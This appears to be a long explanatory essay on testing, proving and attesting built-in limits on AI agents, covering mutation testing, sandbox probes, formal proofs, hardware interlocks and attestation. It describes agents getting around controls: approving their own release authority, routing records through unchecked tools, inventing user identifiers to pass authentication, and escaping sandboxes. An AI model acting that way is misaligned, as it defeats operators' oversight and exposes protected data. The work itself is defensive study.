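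A tester can still try forbidden actions and see whether they fail. If an agent tries to send a file to an outside server and the file never arrives, the limit may have blocked it, or the server may have been offline. A run without the limit would settle this. It would also show how much legitimate work the limit prevents and whether the tests would detect a broken limit.

### Test access in chips and chemical plants

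A chip contains many memory cells that a tester can't reach through the chip's pins, so designers add a scan chain, a circuit that links the cells into a long line. In test mode, a tester can shift a chosen pattern into the cells, run the chip for one step and shift the result out. An attacker who can enter test mode can read secrets the same way, and researchers have recovered encryption keys through scan chains.

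Some manufacturers close this access before sale by blowing fuses, tiny links in the chip that nobody can restore, so the off switch exists only during testing. The manufacturer then can't repeat the tests if a customer returns a faulty chip. Attackers have also bypassed some fuses by disturbing a chip's power supply at the moment it reads them.

Industrial safety systems need tests throughout their lives. A system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high may not need to act for years, so a fault can stay hidden. Operators therefore run proof tests, in which they might feed the system a false high-pressure signal and check its response. To keep the plant running during the test, they often bypass part of the system.

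If hidden faults occur at a low rate of λ per year and the operators test every *T* years, the average chance that the system fails when needed is about λ*T*/2. With λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, this chance is 1%. Bypassing the system for eight hours adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the average for the year. If someone forgets to remove the bypass for a month, the average rises to about 9%.

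This kind of mistake contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. A storage tank overflowed because a safety switch failed to stop the filling. Staff had left the switch inoperable after a test because they didn't know its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position.

Operators can avoid some bypasses by closing a valve only partway. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, without stopping the plant, but it doesn't show that the valve would close tightly.

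### Options for agents

A developer can compile a separate test build that leaves out the limit and run it only on isolated machines, so the deployed product still has no off switch. But the tests don't prove that the two builds are otherwise identical, or that nobody will install the test build by mistake. To reduce these risks, the developer can confine the difference to one small file and sign the builds with different keys, so that production machines reject the test build.

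Testers can also keep the real check and simulate what happens after it. For example, the gateway that checks an agent's emails could run as usual but pass approved messages to a dummy mail server, which records them without sending them. If a forbidden message reaches the dummy server, the check has failed, but the message isn't sent. Testers can confirm that the dummy server is working by checking that a permitted message arrives.

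This doesn't test the real mail server, which might forward copies under a rule the dummy lacks. The test also misses any route around the gateway. Hempel and colleagues' benchmark results for Kairos have a similar gap, because the benchmark runs used simulated tools instead of the virtual machine.

The developer can also use mutation testing, which means breaking copies of the limit on purpose and running the tests on each copy. If the tests still pass on a copy with the check removed, they would also pass if the deployed system had no check. Mutation testing measures the quality of the tests, so it doesn't show that the deployed limit works. It also covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to insert.

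### What a run without the check can reveal

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that allows an agent's command, refuses it or refers it to a person. A switch controlled enforcement and was off by default so that new measurements would be comparable with older ones. Jing ran 57 harmful scripts and 8 harmless ones with enforcement off and then on.

With enforcement on, the gate stopped all 57 harmful scripts and none of the harmless ones. With it off, only 25 of the harmful scripts had a forbidden effect, so the comparison shows that the gate also stopped 32 scripts that had no observed effect without it. The switch leaves enforcement off by default, which is reasonable in a research tool but would be a serious flaw in a product.

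The runs without enforcement also damaged the experiment. One script wiped the log, destroying 47 rows of results. Another run deleted decoy files that the next run needed, which made the gate appear to let an attack through. Jing traced the error to the damaged environment and began restoring it before every run. A test build also needs a disposable environment, with the log stored outside it.

### What broken copies reveal about the tests

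Jing's gate gave the right answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test set. Jing then altered the gate in 50 ways and ran a larger collection of tests, which detected 46 of the changes. One change, to how the gate handled file paths containing shortcuts, went undetected because no test included such a path in the relevant place. The presence or absence of a single decoy file determined whether the tests could detect another change.

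Ordinary tests are much worse at detecting extra permissions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, studied ten systems in which several agents share tools, but rules forbid some agents from using certain ones. They made 1,084 altered copies of these systems, and 177 of the copies let an agent make a tool call that the original forbade.

| Set of tests | Share of the 177 faults detected |
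|---|---|
| Random tenth of all the tests | 40% |
| One or two tests per agent, as in a task benchmark | 50% |
| Quick check of the agents nearest the starting point | 56% |
| Every agent, handover, and permitted or forbidden tool | 100% |

Most tests in the smaller sets have agents do their jobs, which an agent with an extra permission can still do. The full set's 100% is guaranteed because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a fault only if at least one test in that set could expose it.

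The hardest faults to detect were missing restrictions on tools that something else still blocked the agent from calling. The smaller sets found 19% to 28% of these faults. Such a fault does no harm by itself, but one more mistake could let the agent call the tool.

Mutation testing can also reveal that a verifier misses an entire type of fault. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that extracts access-control policies and then verifies them, and reports that the verifier detected none of the inserted faults of one type. Its developers had released it without noticing the gap, and a fix raised detection to 100%.

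### Sending actions straight to the boundary

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used a real model, which sometimes didn't try a forbidden tool even when an altered copy allowed it. Fokou had a bigger problem when testing OpenParallax. The three models in the first trials refused every harmful request, so those trials couldn't show whether the checks behind the models worked.

Fokou therefore developed assume-compromise evaluation, which treats the model as already under an attacker's control. The test program skips the model and sends proposed actions, 280 harmful and 50 legitimate, directly to the checking layer. Khan's tests of stop commands also ran without a model.

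| | No checks | Default mode | Strictest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 0 of 280 | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 280 of 280 (100%) |
| Legitimate actions blocked | Not applicable | 0 of 50 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The three harmful actions that got through in default mode were a file deletion, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that lists environment variables, which often contain passwords. The reviewing model classified all three as harmless.

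The harmful actions came from the OpenParallax project itself, and Fokou improved the rules after seeing which actions got through. The changes included new rules for credential files and 17 new patterns for shell attacks. The final score therefore partly measures how well the rules fit attacks that Fokou had already seen. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests resemble later use, so it doesn't directly apply to these results. Testing with attacks written by outsiders and kept secret until the rules were final would give stronger evidence.

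The strictest mode also blocks many legitimate actions. It applies a trained classifier to every type of action, including seven that the default mode exempts. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong blocks because it was trained on prompt-injection text rather than agent actions. If each legitimate action independently had a 36% chance of being blocked, a five-action task would finish without a wrong block only about 11% of the time. Fokou warns that such errors can lead users to disable a safety layer. The default mode wrongly blocked 0 of 50 legitimate actions, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

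In Fokou's breakdown of 280 blocked actions, the written policy stopped 43, the pattern matcher and classifier together 163, the reviewing model 73, and a simulated human decision one. The evaluation therefore tests these checks more than it tests the separation between the agent and the engine, which no setting can remove. Every test action went through the proper channel, so the results don't show whether a compromised agent process could avoid that channel. The process also attempts forbidden actions at launch, which tests this more directly.

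An earlier check can also stop a test case before it reaches the check being tested. Fokou wrote 12 cases to test human approval, but earlier layers stopped eight of them. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes the same problem with a harness that checks actions before they reach a sandbox. If the harness refuses an action, the test doesn't show whether the sandbox works. The tester needs attempts that pass the earlier check, such as writing to a protected file under another name, and an independent observer that records what happened.

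### Correct rules with missing tools

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for agents that help plan military operations. In one simulation, an agent arranges medical evacuations and may share casualty records only with approved medical networks. The monitor applies each proposed action to a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule.

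The researchers could safely remove the monitor because the world was simulated. A planner that didn't know the rules broke them in 77% of 400 missions without the monitor and in none with it. Adding the monitor reduced the share of missions that delivered the record from 100% to 85%, because some had no permitted destination within reach.

The monitor also stopped all nine attacks designed for the evacuation scenario. The researchers then looked for other ways to achieve the same effects and found that three of the five tools that could place a record somewhere skipped the location check. These tools created a record, copied one, or produced a summary from one. Without triggering a rule, an agent could copy a record straight to a forbidden network, or open a connection to that network while no protected record existed and create the record afterwards.

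The rule about approved networks was correct, and rewriting it would not have helped. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools, not the set of rules. If a perfect rule covers only four of five tools, an agent can still get around it through the fifth, and adding a new tool can create a gap even if nobody changes the rules.

The agent could also give itself permission to share a record. Sharing required a release authority, but the agent had access to the tool that granted it, so it approved its own release and then sent the record. The repaired system logs who granted each authority and ignores any that the agent granted itself.

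The researchers had found the three unchecked tools through separate accidents, so they wrote a coverage test. For every tool that can place a record, the test tries to put one somewhere forbidden and passes only if the attempt is refused. All five tools now pass. But someone still has to recognise which tools the test should cover, and the researchers don't claim that their audit found every gap.

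Testing only forbidden actions can miss faults that block permitted ones. In randomly generated missions, the monitor refused all 33 legitimate attempts that depended on one type of authority, because it looked up that authority under the wrong name. The hand-written attacks didn't reveal this bug because they had no authority to look up, so the monitor refused them as expected. Jing similarly pairs forbidden actions with permitted ones, because a gate that refuses everything passes any test made up only of attacks.

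A claim of complete mediation should therefore list the paths it covers. *Metis* (2026) argues that a gate must report which paths to an effect it checks. *Governed MCP* (2026), for example, withdrew its claim that its kernel checked all 123 paths from agents to the system, after a recount showed that the kernel checked 43 of 59 paths.

### Probing a sandbox

A sandbox probe is a program that runs inside a sandbox and tries to access resources the sandbox should block. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* reports which resources it can access, and the company uses it to track changes in agent products. The user may have to ask the agent to run the probe, and the tool doesn't protect against an agent that rewrites the report. Sending the results to an observer outside the sandbox would be safer.

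Testers can use probes to check whether a limit is as strong as its vendor claims. On georgebuilds' scale from 0 to 4, each of the higher network grades implies a claim that testers can try to disprove.

| Claimed grade | Attempt that would disprove the claim |
|---|---|
| 2, software-enforced | Connect from inside without using the proxy |
| 3, kernel-enforced | Remove the filter during the session with the operator's rights |
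| 4, structural | Find a network device inside the sandbox |

A probe inside the sandbox can't fully test the grade 3 claim, because the claim also covers the operator. Someone outside the sandbox has to try to remove the filter.

Some assessments don't test the boundary. LatticeFlow's evaluation of Claude's managed agents reads the environment type from the configuration and gives full marks if the type is "cloud", which assumes that the provider's boundary works.

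*RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that use computers, is stricter. It tests the boundary before each run, using the same account as the agent, and doesn't count the run if an isolation check fails. A similar check might have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations before the agents used it.

The probes also have to run under different settings, because a built-in limit must hold under all of them. With 20 on/off settings, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 12 days to test at one per second. Eight well-chosen combinations can cover all four on/off states of every pair of settings. Testing these would detect any fault that depends on one or two settings, but it could miss one that depends on three, or on an unusual value such as a wildcard in an address list. For OpenParallax, this method would show whether the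 forbidden keys have any effect when they appear in the configuration file.

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can break out of a common type of sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, every successful escape relied on a known misconfiguration or a published flaw.

### Testing again after every change

A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes one for a sandbox around Claude. The procedure runs 18 fixed checks and, if all pass, has Claude devise and try ten new ways to escape. Any failed check or successful escape makes the whole test fail, so developers can use it to reject a faulty update automatically. A failed check also shows which defence has stopped working.

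The ten new attempts are weaker evidence than the fixed checks, because their quality depends on the model and an inconclusive attempt doesn't fail the test. The fixed checks are easier to compare from one version to the next, but they cover only routes that someone has already listed.

A new tool requires new tests even if the developer changes nothing else. The largest system in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study had 12 agents and 12 tools, with 132 forbidden combinations of agent and tool. Adding a tool that only one agent may use would create 11 more to test. The developer also has to check whether the tool gives agents another way to cause an effect that an existing rule restricts.

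Changing the model doesn't alter a check that runs outside it, so direct tests of the boundary should give the same results. But the new model may try routes the old one never used, which is a reason to repeat the open-ended attempts. An update to the operating system or harness can change the boundary itself, so the developer has to repeat the direct tests too.

The tests can also become outdated. Jing's mutation tests do not run if the gate's code no longer matches the version they were written for. Otherwise, a planned alteration might not create the intended fault, and the score would look normal but no longer measure what it was meant to.

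*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that a substantial share of regression tests written by language models accepted an existing fault as correct behaviour. In one example from SciPy, a scientific software library, the researchers had reversed a check so that an ordinary request caused an error. The generated test passed only if that error occurred, so it passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed it.

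The same could happen with a sandbox. If an agent's shell can already reach the internet when a model writes the tests, the model may write a test that expects that access. The developer therefore has to base the expected results on the written limit, not on what the system currently does.

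## How much can formal proof establish?

A formal proof can cover every input, including untested ones, because it derives a statement about a program from the program's definition and a list of assumptions. In a machine-checked proof, software called a proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

To know what such a proof establishes for a built-in limit, it helps to keep three things apart:

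- **The written policy** is a precise statement of what must never happen.
- **The model of the enforcement code** is a mathematical description of how the check works.
- **The code that runs** is the program installed on the machine.

Many proofs show only that a formal model of the system satisfies the policy. A second proof, or weaker evidence such as testing, has to connect that model to the running code. For SoundGate, Khan relied on random tests to make this connection. No proof can show that the written policy is what the operator wanted.

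### A budget rule, step by step

One example is the gateway that reserves each call's maximum cost before forwarding the call. Let *B* be the cap, *S* the money spent so far and *R* the total of all open reservations. The policy requires *S* ≤ *B* at all times.

This statement is too weak to prove directly. With a $100 cap, $90 spent and $16 reserved, the policy holds for now, but spending could reach $106 once the reserved calls finish. The proof needs the stronger statement *S* + *R* ≤ *B*, which is an invariant, meaning it is true at the start and every step keeps it true.

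| Step | Condition | Change | Why the invariant holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *B* ≥ 0 | *S* = 0 and *R* = 0 | 0 ≤ *B* |
| Reserve *x* | *x* ≥ 0 and *S* + *R* + *x* ≤ *B* | *R* rises by *x* | The condition guarantees it |
| Settle a reservation of *x* at actual cost *c* | 0 ≤ *c* ≤ *x* | *R* falls by *x* and *S* rises by *c* | *S* + *R* changes by *c* − *x*, which is never positive |
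| Refuse a request | The reserve condition fails | None | Nothing has changed |

By induction, the invariant holds after any number of steps in any order. Since *R* is never negative, *S* ≤ *B* follows.

Writing the proof also shows that it depends on each call costing no more than its reservation (*c* ≤ *x*). Without this condition, the proof assistant would reject the settling step. The gateway can't enforce this condition because the provider decides what to charge, so it has to remain an assumption about the provider.

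The proof treats *B* as an unknown, so it holds for any cap an operator could enter, even a trillion dollars. If the gateway also refuses to load any cap above $1,000, the developer can prove that *S* ≤ $1,000 under every setting the program accepts. A single proof can cover every combination of settings.

This model assumes that numbers can grow without limit, which is often untrue in real programs. Suppose the program counts cents in a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after 4,294,967,295. If $98 of a $100 cap is already committed, a request to reserve 4,294,960,000 cents (about $43 million) would bring the counter to only 2,504 cents. The program would approve the request even though the proof is correct, because the proof applies only to the model, where the counter never returns to zero.

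### seL4, a proved kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to a few basic functions such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that connects the specification to the C code. They first showed that a detailed design does only what the abstract specification allows, and then that the C code does only what the design allows.

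In the proof, user programs may do anything with the memory they can access. The result therefore covers malicious programs without describing them, and applying it to an agent would not require a formal description of the language model.

| | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines |
| Effort to design and write the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Effort to prove it correct | About 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and methods |

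The developers expected a similar kernel to need only about six person-years of proof, because they could reuse the tools. Student projects and work on another version had already found 16 defects in the code. Verification found another 144, many of them simple slips such as typos.

Changing a proved program can take a lot of new proof work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the seL4 kernel's code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. Adding a simpler, independent function took less than a week of proof work. The proofs have also grown as they cover more properties and processor types, and *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that they total more than a million lines.

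For some versions, the proofs now extend from the C code down to the machine code. Others show that the kernel prevents programs from changing or learning data without authorisation. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside them:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct.
- The hardware must work as described, and nobody may have tampered with it.
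- Devices that write directly to memory, such as many network cards, must not overwrite the kernel.
- The proof that secrets don't leak covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, so it establishes less than full noninterference.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years, no one has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code, but people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code. This is the project's own account, but it suggests that the proof's assumptions are the right place to look for faults.

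The proofs also apply only to particular versions. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists nine, and only one, for a 32-bit Arm board, has proofs of all the main properties. The version for 64-bit x86 processors, which many servers use, has a proof of functional correctness but not of the security properties. seL4's support for several processor cores and for virtual machines on x86 is unverified. A company that runs agents in virtual machines on an ordinary server therefore couldn't get the full guarantee by installing seL4.

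Even the fully verified version of the kernel must be set up correctly. If an operator gives the agent write access to the memory of the program that checks its actions, a correct kernel will let the agent alter that program. Some versions include a verified program that sets up access rights exactly as a written description specifies, but someone still has to write that description correctly.

### Agenra, a proved gate for agents

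In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) apply proof to the check on an agent's tool calls. They wrote the core of their system in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Many of the functions they proved correct are the same ones the system runs, so those proofs don't need a separate model of the code.

In the main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The policy requires that a designated tool remove the private fields and that Alice's address come from the company directory. A person may also have to approve the exact message.

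When the agent proposes the email, the core checks these conditions. It then deducts the email from the agent's quota and uses up the approval before the surrounding Python program calls the mail tool. If the tool fails, the agent gets neither back, so it can't send a second copy by retrying after an unclear error.

| What the proofs establish | What they leave to trust |
|---|---|
| No permission exceeds its quota | Every call goes through the core, one at a time |
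| The email goes to the address that the designated lookup returned | The directory has the right address |
| The message came from the designated tool | The tool really removes the private fields |
| Each approval covers one exact call and works once | The reviewer made a good decision |

The tools must also do only what their declarations state. In one test, a tool could delete more than its declaration listed, and the check allowed an undeclared deletion. The Python code that translates the policy and passes on the calls is also unproved. If an agent can run its own code in the same Python process, it may bypass the core entirely.

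The policy can also be incomplete. An early version required the message to be public but didn't require it to come from the designated tool. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their agent trials, the core correctly applied this policy and let through five messages from the wrong source. A new rule blocked all five. That rule still accepts an attacker's text if the agent runs it through the designated tool first, and preventing this requires another rule.

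In trials with fixed attacks, one unguarded model sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs and another in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did an ordinary guard that the researchers wrote by hand. These trials therefore don't show that the proofs added protection. The advantage of the proofs is that they cover sequences of calls that no trial included.

Agenra also helps with policy changes, which can have surprising effects. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and a second allows a single deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B. An operator now widens the first permission to cover either file. The core uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the agent can no longer delete B afterward. The new policy also allows the agent to delete A twice.

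Shivakumar and colleagues can prove that some policy changes preserve every sequence of calls the old policy allowed. They wrote 51 test changes, and their method certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change isn't necessarily safe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second email.

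### Safe steps and finished tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that formally guarantees the safety of an agent's whole task. Monitors that check actions as they happen are the most mature approach, but their guarantees cover only one action or a short sequence. Other tools can check a complete workflow in advance, but only if it is fixed, and most agents decide what to do next as they go.

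Exhaustive search doesn't solve this problem, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly with their length. In Agenra's email example, checking every sequence of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, while checking sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds. Induction avoids the search, but someone first has to find an invariant that captures what "safe" means for the task.

Dantas and colleagues consider writing the specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But a proof based on a mistranslated rule would still look as convincing as one based on the right rule.

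Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested agents on airline and retail customer service. Its checks stopped up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. When the agents did complete a task, they often did so unsafely, mainly because they invented user identifiers to get past authentication.

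Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one unreplicated study. Sah and Sah also used two fairly small models. In another study in the review, a system called Agent-C replaced forbidden actions with permitted ones instead of only blocking them, and GPT-5's completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. How enforcement affects task completion therefore seems to depend partly on what the system does after refusing an action.

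Regardless of these figures, a proof that an agent takes no forbidden action doesn't show that it will finish its task. A gate could compare each identifier with real customer records, but Dantas and colleagues found no system in their review that does this.

### Guarantees about the outside world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has the much larger goal of giving quantitative guarantees about an AI system's effects in the world. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be that the probability of a certain harm is below one in a million.

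A proof about the email agent's gate can establish that the gate releases at most one message to Alice. A guarantee about the world, such as that the message won't help anyone commit fraud, would require a model of what Alice and everyone she talks to might do with it.

Instead of predicting exactly what will happen, a world model can be a sound over-approximation, which includes every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. The verifier can't prove anything useful if the model includes too many impossible outcomes, and a proof gives false confidence if the model omits a real danger.

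Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the risks that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, the starting conditions would be very hard to measure accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what some biological proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

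*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach against both. Supporters point out that the approach allows for degrees of assurance, including estimated probabilities, and doesn't promise perfect safety. That makes the goal more realistic, but a probability calculated from a world model is only as reliable as the model. One commenter on the post asks how anyone could make a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to require. The critics have the stronger case, because a proof can't show whether its world model has left something out.

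The two sides disagree less about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Another commenter on the post thinks software security is the part of the plan most worth saving.

Proving software correct has also become much easier since 2024. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can complete proofs about systems software written in Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the 849 tasks, at an average cost of about $14 each, while the older o4-mini completed 17% with the same kind of setup. On 460 tasks without the supporting lemmas (intermediate results that make a proof easier), Opus 4.5 completed 87% at about $52 each. These costs are tiny compared with the person-years of work that seL4 required, though a benchmark task is far smaller than a kernel. People still have to decide what the proofs should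 establish.

### What a developer can prove today

A developer who wants a proved limit today should put it in a small gate outside the model. The rules should concern only what the gate can observe, such as the amount of a reservation, the recipient's address or whether an approval is still unused. The developer can then prove that no sequence of requests gets a forbidden action through the gate, under any configuration it accepts. seL4 shows that such proofs are possible for nearly 9,000 lines of code, but nobody has come close to one for Linux or a large language model.

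A formal proof needs a written list of assumptions, with evidence for each. One assumption is complete mediation, meaning that every tool request passes through the gate. A kernel rule that lets tools connect only to the gate supports this assumption, and testers can try to get around the rule. Billing records can show whether a provider ever charged more than the gateway reserved. If the gate runs on Linux, the developer has to assume that the kernel protects the gate's memory.

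The proof also applies only to the program the developer analysed. An operator with full control of the machine can install a different one, and an outsider can't tell from the proof which program is running.

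## What can hardware add, and how can an outsider check that a limit is running?

An operator who controls a machine can replace a proven gate with a different program. Hardware can help in two ways. A circuit can enforce a limit that no software on the machine can rewrite. A processor can also sign a record of the software it started, which a customer or an inspector can check from outside.

### The radiation machine without interlocks

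The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with a beam of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with an earlier model, the Therac-20. Both had computers, but the Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. The manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software for these jobs in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal.

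The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that led to two of the Therac-25 overdoses, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. Nobody noticed the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. Engineers normally can't compare the same system with and without a built-in limit, but these two machines come close because they ran similar software.

Some of the faults were race conditions, like the one between ten agents that share a budget. An operator who edited a prescription at the wrong moment could trigger an overdose. Thousands of hours of use had not revealed this fault. AECL's safety analysis had excluded programming errors, and it gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹ without explaining the number.

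At first, AECL repaired faults one at a time. After the sixth accident, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation, and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable, which moves equipment into the beam. AECL also added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is dangerously high. This circuit protects against a wide range of software errors and hardware failures, as Leveson and Turner explain, and it works even if nobody has found the error yet.

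For an agent, a comparable device would be a separate network switch that disconnects the machine once a set amount of data has left. The switch measures the traffic directly, so it doesn't rely on the harness's reports. But its sensor has to work even in the worst case, unlike the Therac-25's dose sensors, which saturated during an overdose and showed a low dose.

### The mining limit that Nvidia lifted by accident

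In February 2021, Nvidia introduced the RTX 3060, a graphics card that halved its own speed when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, Nvidia had described the limit as a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the card's start-up software.

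In March 2021, Nvidia released a driver for developers that removed the GeForce RTX 3060's mining limit in some configurations, though some of the driver's other checks against mining still worked. The driver contained code meant only for internal use, and the card accepted it because Nvidia had signed it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, points out that the driver had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it after Nvidia withdrew the download.

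Nvidia could repair the Ethereum throttle only on new cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) reports that cards shipped from mid-May require a newer driver.

The signature check worked correctly, since Nvidia had signed the driver. But a signature shows only who approved the software, and the approval may have been a mistake. A limit that depends on signed software therefore binds everyone except the holders of the signing key, and it is only as reliable as their procedure for using the key.

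A separate signing key for test builds would have kept the driver from running on retail cards. Requiring signatures from two independent teams would have given someone else a chance to catch the error. The Therac-25's shutdown circuit has no key to misuse, but if the circuit is wrong, a technician has to visit every machine to fix it.

### Attestation, step by step

Suppose a bank hires a vendor whose agent buys market data with the bank's money. The vendor promises that purchases go through a gateway that refuses any budget above $1,000. The bank can't inspect the vendor's server, but the server's processor supports attestation.

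1. **Measured start-up.** Before each piece of software starts, the previous piece computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The processor measures the first piece itself. The machine adds each hash to a running value, *mᵢ* = *H*(*mᵢ*₋₁ ∥ *H*(*cᵢ*)), where *cᵢ* is the *i*-th piece of software, *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two values. Software that starts later can add to this value but can't restore an earlier one, so it can't hide what ran before it.
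2. **Signed report.** The bank sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified. The random number stops the vendor from reusing an old report.
3. **Comparison with a known build.** The bank checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the gateway it expects. To know what that gateway does, the bank needs the source code and a way to build exactly the same program from it, or an auditor who has done this.
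4. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the bank sends the key to its payment account, encrypted so that only the measured software can read it.

The last step uses the evidence to enforce the limit. The vendor can still install a gateway that accepts larger budgets, but that gateway's measurements would differ, so the bank would withhold the key. Without the key, the gateway could not spend the bank's money.

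An attestation report identifies the program that started, which a formal proof does not do. However, the chip maker becomes part of the trusted computing base, because the bank relies on keys that the chip maker certified. A matching report also leaves several questions unanswered.

| What the bank wants to know | Does a matching report show it? |
|---|---|
| Did the expected gateway start on a genuine processor? | Yes, if the processor's signing key is still secret |
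| Is the gateway free of errors? | No, because a faulty program matches its own fingerprint |
| Is the budget cap at the agreed value? | Only if the measurements include the setting |
| Has anyone taken over the gateway since it started? | No, because the start-up measurements stay the same |
| Is another copy running elsewhere without the limit? | No |

The last question matters most if the outsider is a regulator. The bank can protect its own account by controlling the payment key, but the vendor may have other accounts and servers. A regulator who wants to know that no unrestricted copy exists would have to control something every copy needs, or inspect every machine that could run one.

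### Omega, attested agents in the cloud

Cloud companies offer protected virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the company's own software can't read it. These are one type of trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that hardware shields from the rest of the machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs several agents in one such virtual machine and the language model on a protected Nvidia processor.

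Agents in Omega have no network access of their own. Each request to a tool or another agent goes to an orchestrator, which checks it against a policy that the agent can't change. For example, a policy can limit an agent to one purchase per task. Omega separates reasoning from action, as Fokou proposed, and adds attestation so that a user can check the separation from outside.

The user first verifies the platform through attestation. The attestation report includes a fingerprint of the encryption key that the platform will use, so the user knows that their messages go to the software described in the report and not to an impostor. After each task, Omega returns a smaller report that covers the agent, the model, the policy, the user's input and the result, so the user can check which policy applied to each answer. But if the policy's author misspelled the name of the purchasing tool in the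 rule that counts purchases, the count would stay at zero and the report would still match.

| Part that Omega attests | Average time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Language model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| User's input and the result | About 0.2 seconds |

The first task therefore takes almost 26 seconds longer, but Omega can store and reuse most of these measurements. Excluding measurement time, an agent's turns took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter kind of sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than a design that gives each agent its own protected virtual machine.

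These figures come from an incomplete prototype, tested without measured start-up and without the hardware barrier that should separate the agents from the orchestrator. The tests therefore can't show whether the barrier would keep them apart. The researchers estimate that it would add at most 0.03% to the running time, which is plausible because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

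Bodea and colleagues also used a proof tool to verify the exchange of messages. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, the result came from a genuine copy of Omega with the stated configuration, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the processors' own attestation works.

### A constraint profile for each job

Attestation normally describes the software a computer started. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to what an agent does while it runs on a supercomputer. Scientists submit jobs to a scheduling program called Slurm, and an agent gets all the rights of the person who submitted the job. If that person works on three projects, an agent hijacked during one can read the data of all three.

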